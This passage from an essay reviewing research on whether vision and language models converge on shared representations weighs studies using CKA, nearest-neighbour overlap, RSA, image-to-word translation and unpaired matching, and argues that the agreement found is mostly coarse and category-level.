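where *s* is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero. An original score of 0.46 would shrink to 0.10 if τ were 0.40.

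Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation was near 0.85 both before and after. The vision and language models placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

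The "Aristotelian" hypothesis holds that models converge on local neighbourhoods, not on one overall geometry. Its proponents say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but they can share neighbours and still differ in the rest of their geometry.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

An item's nearest neighbour depends on how many items there are to choose from. If a set contains only two cars, a text model and a vision model will probably both pair them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a larger set the two models make sensible but different choices. The vision model finds a car photographed in the same pose, while the text model finds a caption about the same model of car.

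One study measured the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and the language model OpenLLaMA, while increasing the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million.

| Models compared | Neighbours (*k*) | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision with language | 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Vision with language | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give, but models of the same kind agree far more. With *k* at 1, the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew. Some of these pairs were different sizes of the same model, which makes agreement more likely, but DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also kept far more of their overlap than the vision–language pairs did.

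Agreement between vision and language persisted when Koepke and colleagues set *k*, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the items, or about 10 out of 1,024 and 150,000 out of 15 million. They interpret the "local" overlap that passed Gröger and colleagues' correction as equally coarse, since it also used ten neighbours from a set of 1,024. On this reading, the overlap showed that both models put food with food and cars with cars. This seems right to me, since Gröger and colleagues' sets were too small to test anything finer.

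The tendency of more capable language models to be closer to vision models is also weaker than it looked. With a million items and *k* at 10, better language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. The newest models did better on reasoning benchmarks but were no closer to DINOv2, although the trend partly continued when capability was measured by tests of text prediction and common sense.

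Missing detail in the captions could explain all this, so they had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in 1,000 categories. They then compared the agreement between vision and language models with a ceiling, the agreement between pairs of vision models.

| Measure | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| CKA, all photographs | 83–92% |
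| RSA, photographs within one category | 77–85% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |

CKA scores are higher because a few broad patterns dominate them, whereas the RSA here ranks all the distances and gives small differences as much weight as large ones. The RSA score was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, and 0.55 when they added the rest. The weaker patterns were similar across vision models and also across language models, so they weren't noise.

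RSA was lowest for the whole set, not within categories, which doesn't quite fit the summary that the models agree on categories and differ on details. Nearly all pairs in the whole set combine items from different categories, so the low score mostly reflects questions such as whether a particular beagle is closer to a particular piano or lorry. Huh and colleagues could fairly reply that these comparisons are like the earlier one between an orange and Bill Gates. But that reply doesn't explain why the models also disagree about nearest neighbours, the things each model treats as most alike.

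Longer descriptions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise the same details differently. I'm less sure, because the usual protocol averages a language model's representations over all the words, and a detail mentioned 400 words in may barely affect the average. Even a 500-word description leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues' cap on agreement accounts for this missing information, but with that cap the hypothesis no longer predicts that text-only models will fully converge with vision models, however large they become.

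The measured alignment between text and vision models depends partly on the images used to test it. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) sorted the 1,024 Wikipedia images by how much four vision models agreed about them. Alignment with language models was up to twice as high for the images the vision models agreed on most as for those they agreed on least. Brian Cheung had also helped propose the Platonic hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation also depends on the data used to test it. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

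*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. A state that responds to dogs and to the occasional fox at dusk might represent dogs, with some mistakes, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk". Two models could share that state and get a perfect similarity score whichever it represents. This objection counts more against claims that models have found reality itself than against the claim that they group things alike.

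### Translating images into words

Agreement on broad categories is enough to translate roughly between the two kinds of model. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues took many photographs of each thing and many Wikipedia sentences containing its name. For each thing, they averaged a vision model's representations of the photographs and a language model's representations of the name. They used 70% of these pairs to find the rotation that best matched the image averages to the word averages. Then they rotated the remaining image averages and looked for the nearest words among 79,059.

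The best pair of models put a correct word among the nearest 100 for 64% of the held-out things, compared with under 1% when the researchers scrambled the words. The nearest word was correct about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues note that the nearest 100 words correspond roughly to a broad class of meaning, so this result also concerns coarse structure. Larger language models did better. Words with one meaning were easier to match than words with several, presumably because the average for a word like "crane" mixes birds with machinery.

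The best vision model had trained on labelled photographs, so it had already learned some human categories. But a model called MAE, which trained only by filling in hidden parts of photographs, still reached about 55%. People chose what to photograph, so Li and colleagues go too far when they say that the world is the only common source of bias for a language model and a vision model trained this way. The experiment also sorted the photographs by noun before averaging them, so it tested the models on categories people had already made. It shows that the models arrange human categories similarly, but not whether a vision model would form those categories unaided.

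### Asking a text model to see

These comparisons use the representations a language model forms as it processes a caption. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) also recorded representations as the model continued writing. They used Qwen3 models, which were trained only on text. Having the model write 128 tokens about each caption increased its overlap with DINOv2, a vision model. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene increased that overlap further and reduced its overlap with an audio model. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene reduced overlap with DINOv2 and increased overlap with the audio model.

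One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without the instruction to see, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a species of skink and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other dishes.

The instruction increased the overlap only when the model wrote text in response, and lowered it otherwise. Removing sensory words from that text also lowered the overlap. So did adding random visual words to the captions, which suggests that the details had to suit the scene. When a model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions, telling it to imagine seeing them raised its accuracy slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

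So a text-only model can contain visual knowledge that it doesn't use by default. But Wang and colleagues' test sets had only about a thousand items, and moving a rice dish away from a skink only separates broad categories. The gains might disappear among millions of items.

### An agent that learned by acting

A model trained on photographs learns as passively as one trained on text. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared several language models with an agent that learned by acting. The agent moved around a simulated room of coloured balls, boxes and keys, and learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" by imitating a program that already could. Milano and Nolfi used nearest-neighbour overlap to compare how the agent and the language models represented all 108 possible instructions.

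With 15 neighbours, the agreement between the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and the image-and-text model BLIP is 0.66 to 0.70. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures than its table.) The table below shows why this agreement is weaker than it looks. Suppose the two systems agreed only on broad groups, so that each instruction had the same 21 companions in both, but each system ordered them at random. The systems would then share, on average, *k*/21 of their *k* nearest neighbours.

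| Neighbours (*k*) | Agent and Llama | Agreement on groups only | Agent and random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The match suggests that the agent's and Llama's representations form similar groups but have little else in common. Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others, so the groups may mostly reflect verb phrases such as "go to" and "pick up". Milano and Nolfi compared the agent with random vectors but not with an untrained agent, which might already have similar representations for instructions that share words. They acknowledge that the agent's world is highly simplified and the vocabulary tiny. The study is an interesting start, but it shows very little about whether a model that reads about lifting acquires the same concept as a person who lifts things.

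### Matching without paired examples

Li and colleagues presented their result as an answer to Bender and Koller, who doubted that a system could connect English text to unlabelled photographs. But their method needed examples of which image went with which word. As few as 297 pairs gave results well above chance. Harnad's dictionary learner would need about the same number of grounded words. Li and colleagues also tried existing methods that use no pairs, but all of them failed because they could recover the right mapping only if they started fairly close to it.

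Matching words to images without known pairs relies only on the distances within each set. For example, three unlabelled piles of photographs might need to be matched to the words "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane". If two piles are similar and the third is very different, the third must be the aeroplanes. Telling the cats from the dogs is harder, because swapping them barely changes how well the distances match. More categories provide more distances to compare, but they also allow more wrong matchings. Ten categories have 3.6 million possible matchings, and 30 have about 10^32.

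Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, developed a better way to search the possible matches between images and words, and tried it with 33 vision models and 27 language models. For many small sets of categories, distances alone were enough to match images to words better than chance. They also built a simple image classifier without any labelled images. But accuracy varied a great deal with the choice of categories. They developed a method for finding sets likely to work, and they say a good match isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary set.

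Colours may be a case where text models and vision models arrange things alike. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the counts to work out a layout of colours. This layout roughly matched both human colour perception and the layout in text-trained models. But they aligned the layouts using the known identity of each colour, so the result doesn't show that a learner without that information could tell the correct match from one with the colour circle rotated.

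According to the abstract of *Aligning to learn*, an ICLR workshop talk, the natural environment contains enough information to match such systems without pairs, and children appear to match them when they learn the names of objects. But children also have parents who point at a dog and say "dog", and a few such pairs remove most of the ambiguity. Søgaard's claim that text and images have only one good match is therefore plausible for some small sets of distinctive things, but unproven for a whole vocabulary.

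### Why agreement with a vision model is indirect evidence

In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) point out that vision models don't always see the world as people do, and describe work that reorganises the models' representations to be more like ours. Even if a text model resembles a vision model and the vision model resembles people, the text model doesn't necessarily resemble people.

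The arithmetic of correlations shows how much room there is. Let *a* be the correlation between the text model's distances and the vision model's, and *b* the correlation between the vision model's and people's. The correlation between the text model's distances and people's can be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, the text model's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Even if both are 0.8, it could be as low as 0.28. Such low values are unlikely, since the text model, the vision model and people probably agree for similar reasons, but only comparing the text model directly with people can rule them out.

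Disagreement with a vision model doesn't show that a text model lacks human concepts. In Koepke and colleagues' example, the text model matched a car to another of the same make and model, regardless of pose. Many people would do the same if asked which cars were alike. A vision model may give weight to a photograph's angle, lighting and background, which aren't part of a person's concept of a car. Comparisons with vision models also cover only things that people can photograph, so they can't test whether a text model has the human concept of justice.

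Simkova and colleagues found that people's responses to pictures and words don't match perfectly either. But their study used different images and a different task, so it doesn't show how closely text and vision models could be expected to agree. To set a fair ceiling, people would have to arrange the same photographs and descriptions that the models processed.
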